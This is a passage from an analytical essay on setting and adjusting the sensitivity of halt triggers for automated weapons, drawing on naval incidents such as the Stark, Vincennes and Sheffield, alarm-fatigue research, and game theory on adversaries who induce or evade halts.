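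The captain will rarely know which row applies. Suppose the choice during a raid is between 1.0 and 2.15, and one unit of harm is the harm of a false halt during that raid. Over 10,000 engagements, staying at 1.0 does about 1,000 more units of harm than moving to 2.15 if anomalies are still rare. If anomalies have become ten times as common, moving to 2.15 does about 2,700 more units than staying at 1.0. The captain should therefore stay at 1.0 if there is more than about a 27% chance that anomalies have become ten times as common.

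Jamming can also reduce d′. If d′ fell to 1 because anomalous scores moved closer to sound ones, a threshold of 2.15 would miss about 87% of anomalies. The best threshold in the raid with jamming would be about 0.4, with 35% false halts and 27% misses. The trigger would then work poorly at any setting, and the captain might do better to rely on another radar or move the ship.

So whether a higher threat calls for more halts or fewer depends on facts that a navy can measure. Some of the evidence comes from the ship's own halts. At a threshold of 1.0, about one halt in 20 is genuine if the base rate is 1%, and more than seven in 20 are genuine if it is 10%. If a crew found that seven of its last 20 halts were genuine, it would have good reason to leave the threshold alone, provided the operators had judged those halts correctly. Over a longer period, the navy could count the anomalies in a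 sample of engagements at each warning level, including those that were not halted.

### Did the US Navy overcorrect after the Stark?

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf look like a force failing to fire and then becoming too ready to fire. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet launched two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship had tracked the jet and sent it radio warnings, but never fired at it or at the missiles, and its automatic Phalanx gun was on standby. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

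Some evidence suggests that the Stark incident contributed to the Vincennes incident. After the Stark, the American military revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. In his 1988 endorsement of the Vincennes investigation, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revised rules clarified commanders' authority to act against hostile intent. The military had also stressed that commanders did not have to wait until somebody shot at them. The Stark's captain had lost his command, and other captains knew it. A captain who knows this has a strong personal reason to fire at an approaching aircraft that might be hostile.

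The Stark case itself provides evidence against this explanation. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, found that the old rules had already allowed the ship to defend itself before taking a hit. He blamed the captain and his watch officers for not recognising the danger in time. The crew never assembled clear evidence of an attack, so an overly strict threshold did not stop them from acting on it. If Sharp was right, revising the rules addressed a problem that had not caused the deaths.

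The captain of the Vincennes was also acting on wrong information. Several of his crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis system recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. A captain with a stricter standard might still have fired at what his crew described as a descending fighter that ignored repeated warnings.

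Another captain, David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same airliner under the same rules and concluded that it was not a threat. He later wrote an article in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* criticising the Vincennes for its aggressiveness. His judgement suggests that the revised rules did not make the shootdown inevitable. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Sides was not fighting Iranian boats and the airliner was not heading for it.

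The threat had also changed. In April 1988 an Iranian mine nearly sank another American frigate, and the two navies fought a one-day battle. By July it was reasonable to be somewhat readier to fire, so greater readiness alone would not prove an overcorrection.

Two incidents cannot show that American ships became more ready to fire after the Stark. If hostile and civilian aircraft sometimes look alike, a navy that never changed its threshold would eventually make both kinds of mistake. Detecting a change would require comparing all encounters before and after the Stark, including the many that ended without a shot. Overcorrection after the Stark plausibly contributed to the Vincennes shootdown, but the evidence is much stronger for the crew's misreading of the aircraft's altitude and identity.

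Adjusting the sensitivity to the threat helps only if commanders recognise the threat before the attack. The USS Stark's gun was on standby because nobody aboard expected an attack from Iraq, which the United States did not treat as an enemy. An adjustable halt trigger would have been on its peacetime setting for the same reason.

### How expected danger changes people's decisions

Experiments, unlike a single incident, can distinguish a shift in threshold from a failure to tell targets apart. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), the psychologists Joshua Correll, Bernadette Park, Charles Judd and Bernd Wittenbrink had students play a video game in which black and white men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone. The students had a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. Half of the men of each race were armed, so race gave no information about who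 had a gun.

Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for sparing him, a difference of 50. They gained 5 for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him, a difference of 25. The best rule was therefore to shoot whenever the chance of a gun exceeded one in three, whatever the man's race. In the version with a tight time limit, a stereotype about danger led players to set a lower threshold for shooting black men than white men, although they were about equally good at telling guns from harmless objects in both groups.

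Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020) tested the effect of an explicit warning. Taylor put 306 police officers through a simulated trespassing call in which a man suddenly pulled an object from his pocket. When the object was a phone, the man was shot by 28% of officers who had received no further information, 62% of those whom a dispatcher had wrongly told he seemed to be holding a gun, and 6% of those told he was holding a phone.

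If the warning changed only the officers' threshold, it moved that threshold by about 0.9 standard deviations, not much less than the ship's move from 1.0 to 2.15. The officers were not necessarily irrational, because dispatchers are usually right and a report of a gun is a good reason to expect one. In this case the report was wrong, and the officers based their decisions on it.

People do not always respond this strongly. In simpler laboratory tasks, they tend to move their threshold in the right direction but less than they should under the formula, a pattern that the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens calls "sluggish beta". Taylor's result suggests that a vivid warning, even a false one, can strongly affect a trained person's decision, although neither video games nor simulated police calls reproduce the work of an air-defence crew.

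This matters for a halt trigger because the same warning may reach both the captain who adjusts the trigger and the operator who reviews its halts, so one false report could weaken both checks. Suppose intelligence wrongly reports that enemy missiles are on their way. The captain raises the threshold, so the weapon halts for fewer anomalies. When it does halt, the operator already expects a missile and is more likely to re-authorise fire at an airliner. A fixed trigger would at least keep sending doubtful cases to the operator at the usual rate.

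### Fixed settings, presets and free adjustment

A fixed setting avoids this problem and is the easiest to test. It suits a munition with no data link, since nobody can change its threshold after launch and a planner can choose one for each mission. It is harder to justify on a ship that spends months on patrol and then faces a raid. In the table above, a threshold fixed at 1.0 more than doubles the expected harm in two of the four conditions.

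The opposite design lets the captain set the threshold anywhere between two bounds. The upper bound would be the highest threshold that keeps misses within the legal cap, and the lower bound would be the lowest threshold at which one person can still review every halt. The captain could then adjust for small changes in conditions, but the gain would be small because expected harm changes slowly near the best threshold. In all four conditions in the table, a threshold within 0.3 of the best one raises expected harm by less than 10%. The 3.4% gain in Kish and colleagues' model is consistent with this.

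If four presets were spaced evenly between −0.2 and 2.15, one would be within 0.3 of any best threshold in that range. To choose the right one, the captain would need to know β only to within a factor of about three. Presets with names as familiar as weapons hold, tight and free would also be easier to order over a noisy radio and to record in a log.

Presets are also easier to test with a crew. Engineers can calculate the error rates for every position of a dial from one set of recorded scores, but they need exercises with real people to measure how many halts an operator can review in an hour, and how well. A navy has the resources to run those exercises for four settings but not for forty. Lawyers can also review four settings in advance, each with its own miss rate and its own limits on where the ship may use it.

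A captain should have evidence about anomalies as well as the threat before switching to a less sensitive preset. The captain could first check for jamming, count how many recent halts were genuine, and ask how many friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby. If the answers are unavailable, the calculation for the ship favours keeping the current preset unless the captain is fairly confident that anomalies are still rare. Jamming by itself would be a reason to switch to a more sensitive preset, at least until a raid began.

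Raising the sensitivity could require less authority than lowering it. On the Navy's engine panel, a technician can press the emergency stop whichever station has control of the engine, while the battle override normally needs the commanding officer's approval. Similarly, the ship's operator could be free to choose a more sensitive preset at once, but need the captain to choose a less sensitive one. Where false halts could kill many people, as in a city's air defence, the operator's freedom would also need a limit, because a nervous operator could stop the defence repeatedly during an attack.

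A relaxed setting can stay in place after the reason for it has passed. If the captain raised the threshold to 2.15 for a raid and nobody lowered it afterwards, the ship would do 82% more expected harm on patrol than it needed to. The Department of Defense's guidelines deal with a similar problem in maintenance. A technician who opens a cabinet may bypass the switch that cuts the power, but closing the door automatically cancels the bypass, so the protection returns even if the technician forgets about it. An indicator also shows whenever the bypass is on.

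No physical event would return a halt trigger to its normal sensitivity, so it would need a timer. The relaxed setting might expire after four hours unless the captain renewed it, with a visible countdown and an alarm ten minutes before the end. The main danger is that it expires during an attack, when a sudden rise in false halts would do the most harm. The software could finish any engagement in progress on the relaxed setting and let the captain renew with a single action, though in a long raid the captain would still have to attend to this during the fighting. A shorter period would limit the harm from a forgotten setting, but the captain would have to renew more often and would be more likely to do so out of habit. Requiring the captain to enter the current count of genuine halts at each renewal would add a basis for the decision besides the threat.

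## What if the enemy can cause halts?

If a halt stops the ship from firing for 20 seconds, an attacker has a reason to cause one while a missile is in the air, and will adapt its jamming to the ship's threshold. The calculations so far have assumed that jamming may become more or less common, but not in response to the threshold.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004) point out in *Configuration of Detection Software* that ordinary decision theory assumes a firm's settings do not influence what fraudsters do. The β rule makes the same assumption, which fails when an enemy can cause halts. Suppose an enemy can raise the scores of sound engagements by one standard deviation without degrading the ship's picture of the target. False halts then rise from 16% to 50% of sound engagements at a threshold of 1.0, and from 1.6% to 12.5% at a threshold of 2.15.

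The enemy can also choose when to cause a halt. If 1 in 20 targets declared on an ordinary patrol is a real attack, an average false halt has a 5% chance of coinciding with an attack. If the enemy causes halts only during attacks, that chance rises to 100%, so each halt does 20 times as much harm as an average false halt.

Some halts an enemy causes are correct, because jamming has made the ship's picture untrustworthy. Even a perfect anomaly detector would halt whenever this happened, so the enemy could stop the weapon without causing a detector error.

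No fixed response to interference solves this problem. On the earlier figures for the ship that detects objects at 15 kilometres, halting saves more lives than it loses only if more than about 5% of the objects that arrive under interference are airliners. If the ship always halts, the enemy will interfere mainly during real attacks, the share of airliners will fall below 5%, and halting will lose more lives than it saves. If the ship always fires, interference no longer protects missiles. But an enemy who would benefit from the ship shooting down an airliner has a reason to interfere when one is nearby, which could raise the share above 5% again.

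### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Burak Oktenli's proposal, which the Modern War Institute published in August 2026, focuses on what happens after a halt. He describes a munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If one good reading restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon fires by controlling when good readings occur. Oktenli adds that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

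His rule that a weapon should lose permission at once and regain it slowly relies partly on hysteresis, or separate thresholds for stopping and resuming. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so it doesn't switch constantly at 20. The ship could halt when its anomaly score rises above 0.6 and resume only when the score falls below 0.4.

Suppose the score fluctuates around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the ship takes ten independent readings a second. With a single threshold at 0.6, half of all readings fall on the opposite side of it from the previous reading, so the system switches between firing and holding about five times a second. If the system instead halts at 0.6 but resumes only below 0.4, a stray reading would restore permission to fire about once every 50 minutes.

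Hysteresis does not help if the interference stops completely between bursts and the score drops to 0.1. The weapon then needs a dwell time, a minimum period during which the readings must stay good. Oktenli writes that one clean sensor frame should not erase 30 seconds of corrupted evidence. He gives no standard dwell time, because a defence against mass attacks and a munition near civilians need different recovery rules.

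He also wants restored permission to remain valid only while the evidence behind it is unchanged. If the target track, the sensor frame, the navigation solution or the software model changes before the weapon fires, the permission should lapse. Suppose the ship's operator re-authorises an engagement, and then the radar loses the object and opens a new track two seconds later. The new track may belong to a different aircraft, so the operator should have to authorise the engagement again.

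A rule that cancels permission whenever the sensor data changes would be unworkable if taken literally, because a ship that receives ten sensor frames a second would cancel its own permission ten times a second. Designers would have to specify how much change is acceptable. For example, they might let permission stand while the track is unbroken and the match score stays above 0.90. The enemy could exploit this threshold too, because anyone who can break the track can cancel a permission the operator has just given.

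The evidence for the design is thin. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports 350 simulated runs of a related system with hysteresis and dwell times. That system took unsafe actions 3.4% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a single threshold. The figures are Oktenli's own and unreviewed, and he has filed provisional patents on the design. He also proposes physical tests on a small rover, which would count a command as unsafe if it exceeds the speed or turning limit for the rover's current level of permission. A rover that never moved would get a perfect score, so this measure cannot show whether the system restricts the rover too often.

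### One second of interference in every ten

Suppose an enemy interferes for 1 second in every 10, and the readings in the other 9 seconds are sound. A weapon with a single threshold and no dwell time is halted 10% of the time. A weapon that requires 10 consecutive clean seconds before resuming stays halted permanently, because the next burst always comes after 9.

More generally, suppose each burst lasts b seconds, the gap between bursts is g seconds and the dwell time is r seconds. If r is shorter than g, the weapon is halted for (b + r)/(b + g) of the time. Otherwise, it never resumes. The table applies the formula to one-second bursts.

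| Clean seconds required | Time halted, with 1 second of interference in 10 | Interference needed for a permanent halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | continuous |
| 3 | 40% | 1 second in 4 (25%) |
| 5 | 60% | 1 second in 6 (17%) |
| 10 | 100% | 1 second in 11 (9%) |
| 30 | 100% | 1 second in 31 (3%) |

A more cautious recovery rule, which makes the weapon wait longer before resuming, makes it easier for an enemy to switch the weapon off. The caution is worthwhile only if readings that look clean are often corrupt too. If an enemy decoy is producing those readings, a weapon that resumes quickly may fire at whatever the enemy has chosen. Even then, waiting 10 seconds helps only if the deception tends to become visible in that time.

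A more tolerant rule could require 10 clean seconds out of the last 12, whether or not they were consecutive. In this example, it would halt the weapon only 10% of the time. To keep the weapon halted permanently, the enemy would have to interfere for just over 2 seconds in every 12, or 17% of the time instead of 9%. The drawback is that the weapon would sometimes resume immediately after a burst of interference.

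Oktenli also accepts confirmation from another sensor or from the operator, which is more useful here than persistence. If the interference affects the radar but not the infrared camera, the camera could confirm the target during a gap. The operator could also re-authorise the engagement, but under the rule of immediate withdrawal the next burst would cancel that permission within 9 seconds. That leaves time to launch one interceptor, and with bursts every 10 seconds the operator would receive six requests a minute.

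### Does a useful fallback state deny the enemy a sanctuary?

Oktenli anticipates the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and create a sanctuary where the weapon will not attack. He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and links, and that leaving a weapon fully authorised on bad data "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that planners design a fallback state before the mission, so that the weapon loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed.

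Firing on bad data doesn't defeat jamming. But with a halt trigger, jamming can stop a weapon altogether rather than just make it less accurate, which is worth more to an enemy who wants to survive.

The fallback state can reduce what the enemy gains by causing a halt, but how much depends on whether anything else can attack. If the halted munition keeps circling a parked launcher and relays its position, a crewed aircraft can destroy the launcher, so the halt doesn't protect it. If the enemy's interference also blocks the relay, the launcher is safe until the munition's information reaches someone by another route.

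Tracking a missile during a halt helps the ship only if the halt ends in time to fire. If interference prolongs the halt until impact, the interceptors never launch, and only another defence can stop the missile. With the independent gun, which stops 60% of missiles, the ship is still hit 40% of the time.

The Modern War Institute article offers a better answer for this case: some classes of target could remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors support the identification. For example, even with its data link jammed, the ship might still be allowed to fire at an object closing at 900 metres per second if the radar and the camera agree on its course. The enemy would then have to disturb both sensors to stop the ship from firing. But this exception lets the ship continue in conditions that would otherwise cause a halt, so the navy would have to test the exception's miss rate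 separately. The exception would also fail if the two sensors shared a weakness.

### How thresholds change when attackers adapt

Researchers in computer security have studied adaptive opponents for longer. An intrusion detection system watches a network and raises an alarm when activity looks suspicious enough. According to *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), lowering the alarm threshold forces attackers to use weaker attacks if they want to stay hidden, but the defender then wastes more time on false alarms.

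In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In many games between an attacker and a defender who sets a detection threshold, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to choose the threshold at random. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords. If the defender always investigates at 100 guesses a second, a sensible attacker makes 99. If the threshold varies, the attacker risks being investigated at 99 too.

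Lisý and colleagues calculated strategies for ROC curves from a real detection system. In one case, the defender used the threshold best suited to ordinary traffic 54% of the time, and lower ones often enough that the attacker's best response was less than half as intense as before. Across 34 other ROC curves, randomising the threshold cut the defender's expected losses by an average of 15% compared with the best fixed threshold, if the defender committed to the odds and disclosed them. Otherwise, the reduction was 9%. Disclosure helps because an attacker who knows the odds settles for a weak attack, while one who has to guess sometimes attacks harder. The attacker still doesn't know which threshold is in force, because the defender discloses only the odds.

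Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, also find that the defender should randomise its threshold, sometimes setting it so high that the detector catches very little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula et al., 2017) extends the result to detectors that use several kinds of evidence. The attacker's best strategy there is to imitate normal behaviour, using only the patterns that bring the greatest reward. For a halt trigger, this suggests that enemy-designed anomalies will look more like sound engagements than engineers' staged faults do, so d′ will be lower in combat than in testing.

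Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, find that game theory usually lowers a firm's costs compared with decision theory, because decision theory often makes the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When the two methods give similar settings, however, decision theory does as well or better. Game theory also requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, which are hard to obtain. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, dispute the claim that strategic problems need game theory rather than decision theory. With either method, the designer of a halt trigger must let the probability of interference depend on the threshold.

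Random switching can also be worse than a fixed setting. *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation* (Anand, Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) studies an attacker who knows the possible alarm thresholds and feeds false sensor data to an industrial plant without setting off the alarm. The paper proves that switching reduces the average damage if damage rises at a decreasing rate as the average time between false alarms increases. In a counterexample with one sensor and very frequent false alarms, this condition fails and a fixed threshold is better.

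Their comparison also depends on how one averages false alarms. With two sensors and one common detector, their formulas make damage proportional to √(2 ln τ). Spending half the time at each of τ = 10 and τ = 1,000 time steps gives average damage of 2.9, while a fixed threshold at the midpoint of 505 gives 3.5. But the switching system raises a false alarm about every 20 steps, and a fixed threshold with that many false alarms would limit the damage to 2.4. The fixed threshold is therefore better in this example if someone has to deal with every alarm.

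### Which results apply to weapons?

The network attackers in these models try to avoid alarms, whereas an enemy who wants a halt tries to set one off. Even Stanford's naval thesis, whose second model has an adversary choosing which location to attack, assumes that the adversary wants to evade the sensor. A random threshold discourages strong attacks only if detection hurts the attacker. An enemy who wants to be detected can interfere as strongly as possible, so randomising the halt threshold would do little to prevent induced halts.

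The research applies more directly to missed anomalies. An enemy may design a decoy that keeps the anomaly score just below the threshold, so that the weapon fires at the wrong object. Varying the threshold at random would make such decoys less reliable. But if the law requires a cap on misses, every threshold that might be drawn should meet it, since the people on an airliner should not lose that protection by chance. A 5% cap already causes false halts in 36% of the ship's sound engagements, and mixing in lower thresholds would cause more.

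Randomising the recovery rule is more promising against induced halts. Suppose a weapon requires 6 seconds of clean readings before it resumes, and an enemy interferes for 1 second in every 7. The weapon never resumes. If the software instead required either 2 or 10 clean seconds, choosing between them with equal probability after each burst, the same interference would halt the weapon about 71% of the time. The enemy would have to interfere for 1 second in every 3 to halt it permanently. However, half of the draws would let the weapon resume after only 2 seconds of clean readings.

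The finding about secrecy is harder to apply. Disclosing the odds helps only if the attacker believes them, and an army would struggle to convince an enemy that it is telling the truth about classified software. The rule may not stay secret for long either, because the enemy can watch how the weapon reacts or capture one. So a recovery rule should still work reasonably well when the enemy knows it.

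A ship may also face only one serious raid in a decade, which would give its defenders far fewer attacks than network defenders have for estimating how attackers behave. The ship's vulnerability changes from second to second. A halt shortly before the last useful launch time does far more harm than the same halt half a minute earlier, so the enemy will prefer the later one. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) points out that earlier research had not dealt with strategic attacks whose damage depends on the changing state of a physical system.

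Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule as well as the target classifier, and to plot which permissions the weapon holds throughout the attack. Pentagon test procedures already call for adversarial inputs and for exploring degraded states, but he says they do not explicitly require measuring permissions over time. Testers could vary the length and spacing of the disturbances, and record how long the weapon could still engage and how often it resumed on corrupted data. A 10-second dwell time would look prudent in a trial with one long disturbance, because the weapon would recover 10 seconds after the disturbance ended, but a trial with repeated short disturbances would show that the same weapon might never recover.

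## How do false halts change the people who must re-authorise?

A halt prevents a wrong shot only if the operator examines the case before letting the weapon resume. At the ship's threshold of 1.0, about 19 in 20 halts are false, even when no enemy is causing them. An operator who notices this may begin to re-authorise without examining the case.

Suppose the operator re-authorises 60% of halts without examining them and judges the rest correctly. The more sensitive trigger catches 84% of anomalies, but only 34% end in a stopped engagement (0.84 × 0.4). With the threshold at 2.15, the trigger catches 44%. If the operator examines 90% of these halts because they are rarer, 40% of anomalies end in a stopped engagement (0.44 × 0.9). The less sensitive trigger therefore prevents more wrong attacks, with about an eighth as many halts. These examination rates are invented, and the result reverses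 if the operator examines more than about 47% of the more sensitive trigger's halts.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001) separates two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance means acting on the alarm when it sounds, while reliance means trusting that there is no danger when it is silent, and so taking no precautions. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and missed dangers to weaken reliance.

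On the ship, compliance means examining a halted engagement properly. Reliance means leaving the other engagements alone because the trigger hasn't halted them, though the operator could abort any of them. With the threshold at 2.15, the trigger misses 56% of anomalies, so the absence of a halt is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. But the operator sees every false halt and rarely learns of a missed anomaly, so experience will tend to make operators comply too little and rely too much.

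Unlike most alarms, a halt also requires the operator to act in order to disregard it. A pilot can ignore a cockpit warning and keep flying, but a halted weapon cannot fire until the operator re-authorises it. Operators who had lost trust in the halts would therefore re-authorise too quickly. Most alarm experiments measure responses that come late or not at all, so their results apply to halt triggers only indirectly.

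### Do people stop responding to false alarms?

In most laboratory studies, false alarms change how people respond to alarms, at least to some extent. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had people break off from a tracking task to respond to warnings. Participants responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all or nearly none.

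Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while one prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did. The sample was small, but the result suggests that false halts do some damage that the threshold formula leaves out.

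Two studies of professionals at work differ on whether frequent unnecessary alarms slow responses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital, where 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly after a period with more of these alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined 495 alerts that warned American controllers of a possible collision. Of these, 45% were false, but the study found no evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them later. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

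The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could check an alert against what they knew of the traffic. In addition, more than half of their alerts were true, compared with one in 20 of the ship's halts. The study is therefore encouraging for an operator who follows each engagement from the start and gets fairly few false halts. The hospital wards are more similar to the ship at a threshold of 1.0.

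Operators may also trust the target classifier too much. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI aid. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-trust the AI, while those with none were slightly averse to it. In a halted engagement, the classifier has identified a missile, but the anomaly detector has flagged the case as doubtful. Trusting the classifier and distrusting the halts would both lead the operator to re-authorise. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

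### Including lost credibility in the threshold

In *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986), the risk engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell included this problem in a model for choosing a warning threshold. The model combines the signals a warning system receives, how people respond given their memory of earlier alerts, and the consequences. A lower threshold warns people earlier, so they have more time to act, but it also causes more false alerts, which make them less likely to act next time. The best threshold balances these effects over many alerts.

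A simple model of the ship assumes that the operator, like most of the students in Bliss's experiment, examines a share of halts equal to the share that are genuine. The base rate is 1% and d′ is 2, as before.

| Threshold | Anomalies caught | Halts that are genuine | Anomalies stopped after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 95% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 5% | 4% |
| 2.15 | 44% | 22% | 10% |
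| 2.5 | 31% | 33% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 16% | 54% | 9% |

With this operator, the trigger and the review together stop the most anomalies at a threshold of about 2.5. Making the trigger more sensitive than that lets more wrong attacks through, even if the delays from false halts do no harm.

In the first row, a threshold of 0.36 keeps missed anomalies to 5%, but the operator then re-authorises almost everything the trigger catches. A legal cap on missed anomalies should therefore apply to the trigger and the operator together, and testing the software alone cannot show whether a weapon meets it.

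Real operators would probably do better than the students, who had little at stake. An operator knows that one careless approval could kill everyone on an airliner. If operators examined 40% of halts at every threshold, each halt would prevent only 40% as much harm from anomalies as it would if they examined them all. At a cost ratio of 100, the best threshold would then rise only from 1.0 to about 1.45. Choosing between 1.45 and 2.5 requires knowing how operators respond to halts at each setting.

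### HMS Sheffield

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine jet hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield with an Exocet missile. The attack killed 20 people and injured 26, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Medway hosts Falklands veteran for HMS Sheffield remembrance service* (2026). Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, had detected the approaching jets and raised the alarm, but Sheffield's crew took no effective action.

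Earlier false alarms are one possible reason. STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* retells a statement that Nick Batho, the ship's anti-air warfare officer, published in 2006. For several days the British ships had received reports, under the codeword "Condor", of the radar that the Argentine jets carried. Each time, the source turned out to be a friendly Sea Harrier. Batho said this had made everyone more sceptical of such reports. When his colleagues called him back to the operations room for another Condor report, he first asked whether any friendly fighters were in that direction, and the answer was no.

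That was a sensible question, and the answer should have made the warning more credible. Batho gave other reasons for not launching chaff, the clouds of metal strips that draw a missile away from a ship. Sheffield carried only 48 chaff rockets, enough for three full patterns. Batho also believed intelligence reports that Argentina had not yet fitted Exocets to these jets, so he expected an attack with bombs. He was writing 24 years later, after much public blame, and admitted that leaving the operations room had been a serious error of judgement.

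The Navy's Board of Inquiry put more weight on the officers' performance. In passages quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy*, the Board found that quick and correct reactions might have frustrated the attack. It said the officer in charge of the operations room failed to react through "inexperience, but more importantly from inadequacy". The Board traced Batho's mistake to his reading of the intelligence on Argentine forces. It doesn't mention the false alarms in these criticisms. A post in the forum thread *HMS Sheffield -Declassified Report* says Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, described in his memoir several false alarms that day. It says these had made the group's air-defence controller reluctant to use up chaff. This anonymous paraphrase is weak evidence, though it fits Batho's account.

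HMS Coventry D118's *Our War* says that Coventry and Glasgow picked up signs of the same attack on their own equipment and fired chaff. The Royal Naval Association's *4 May* says that Sheffield picked up nothing because it was using a communication system when the jets switched on their radar. Batho said this satellite system jammed the frequencies the radar used. If all three ships had received the earlier Condor reports, false alarms alone cannot explain why only Sheffield failed to respond. The false alarms probably made it easier to doubt a warning that the crew could not confirm.

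Sometimes people silence an alarm. Cazares cites a *New York Times* report that, before the 1987 attack on USS Stark, someone had turned off an audible alarm because "its frequent beeps bothered him". The operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. The report doesn't establish that the beeps were false. A busy warship may pick up many real radars, so even an accurate alarm can sound too often for people to tolerate.

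### Fewer halts, or graded ones

One remedy is to make a larger share of halts genuine without missing many more anomalies. In Cazares's example, adding a second cargo scanner raises the share of alarms that are true from 15% to 81% while missing only two more threats. If the share of alarms inspectors responded to matched the share that were true, they would find about 14 of the 100 threats with the first scanner alone and about 72 with both.

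Cazares also suggests testing such systems on a set of items, half of which contain threats, then calculating what share of alarms would be true at the real base rate. This saves money and is sound for testing equipment, but it could mislead anyone testing operators. If half of the engagements in an exercise were anomalous, 84% of the ship's halts at a threshold of 1.0 would be genuine. Operators would learn to take halts seriously, then find at sea that only 5% are genuine. A navy should measure how operators respond during long exercises in which anomalies are as rare as they are on patrol.

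Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared ordinary alarms with graded ones, which indicated how likely a fault was. People complied more with the graded alarms and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. They performed best when they could also check an alert against the raw data, which Sheffield's crew could not do.

On the ship, a halt above 2.15 could show red and one between 1.0 and 2.15 could show amber. Over 10,000 engagements, about 200 halts would be red and 1,450 amber; 22% of the red halts would be genuine, compared with 3% of the amber ones. Operators would probably examine red halts more carefully than if all halts looked alike. But about 40 of the 84 anomalies caught would be among the amber halts, and operators could learn to approve those without examining them. If there is time, it would be better to run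 a second automatic check on amber halts before operators see them.

### Which halt should the operator see first?

When several halts are waiting, the software must rank them. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues against ranking alerts by anomaly score, because the score measures how unusual a reading is, not how much it matters. It proposes ranking them by their effect on the mission and showing the reasons so that the operator can override the order. The article reports no test of the idea.

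Suppose the ship has halted two engagements at once. One object is a slow drone 25 kilometres away with a very high anomaly score. The other is 15 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second, and its score is just above the threshold. If the operator reviews the drone first and takes 20 seconds over each, it will be too late to fire at the second object. Reviewing the faster object first leaves time for one shot at it, and the drone's review can wait.

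"Mission effect" could be a dangerous measure if it counts only harm to the ship. An airliner poses no threat to the mission, so the software might rank a possible airliner last, and a hurried operator might approve it after only a glance. The ranking should include the harm from shooting at the wrong object. The override is also worth having because the operators and engineers who set the weights can't foresee every situation.

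### Is five seconds enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, and it would not apply to defences against incoming munitions. The group argues that people need about three seconds to become even minimally aware of a situation, that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and that waiting ten seconds can do real harm.

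The first two numbers come from research on drivers. A longer paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2017 experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, in which 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then reconstructed where the cars had been and how fast they were moving. Their sense of the layout stopped improving after about 7–12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. None of the clips lasted five seconds. The participants also weren't judging a machine's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how long people need to notice that a machine is wrong.

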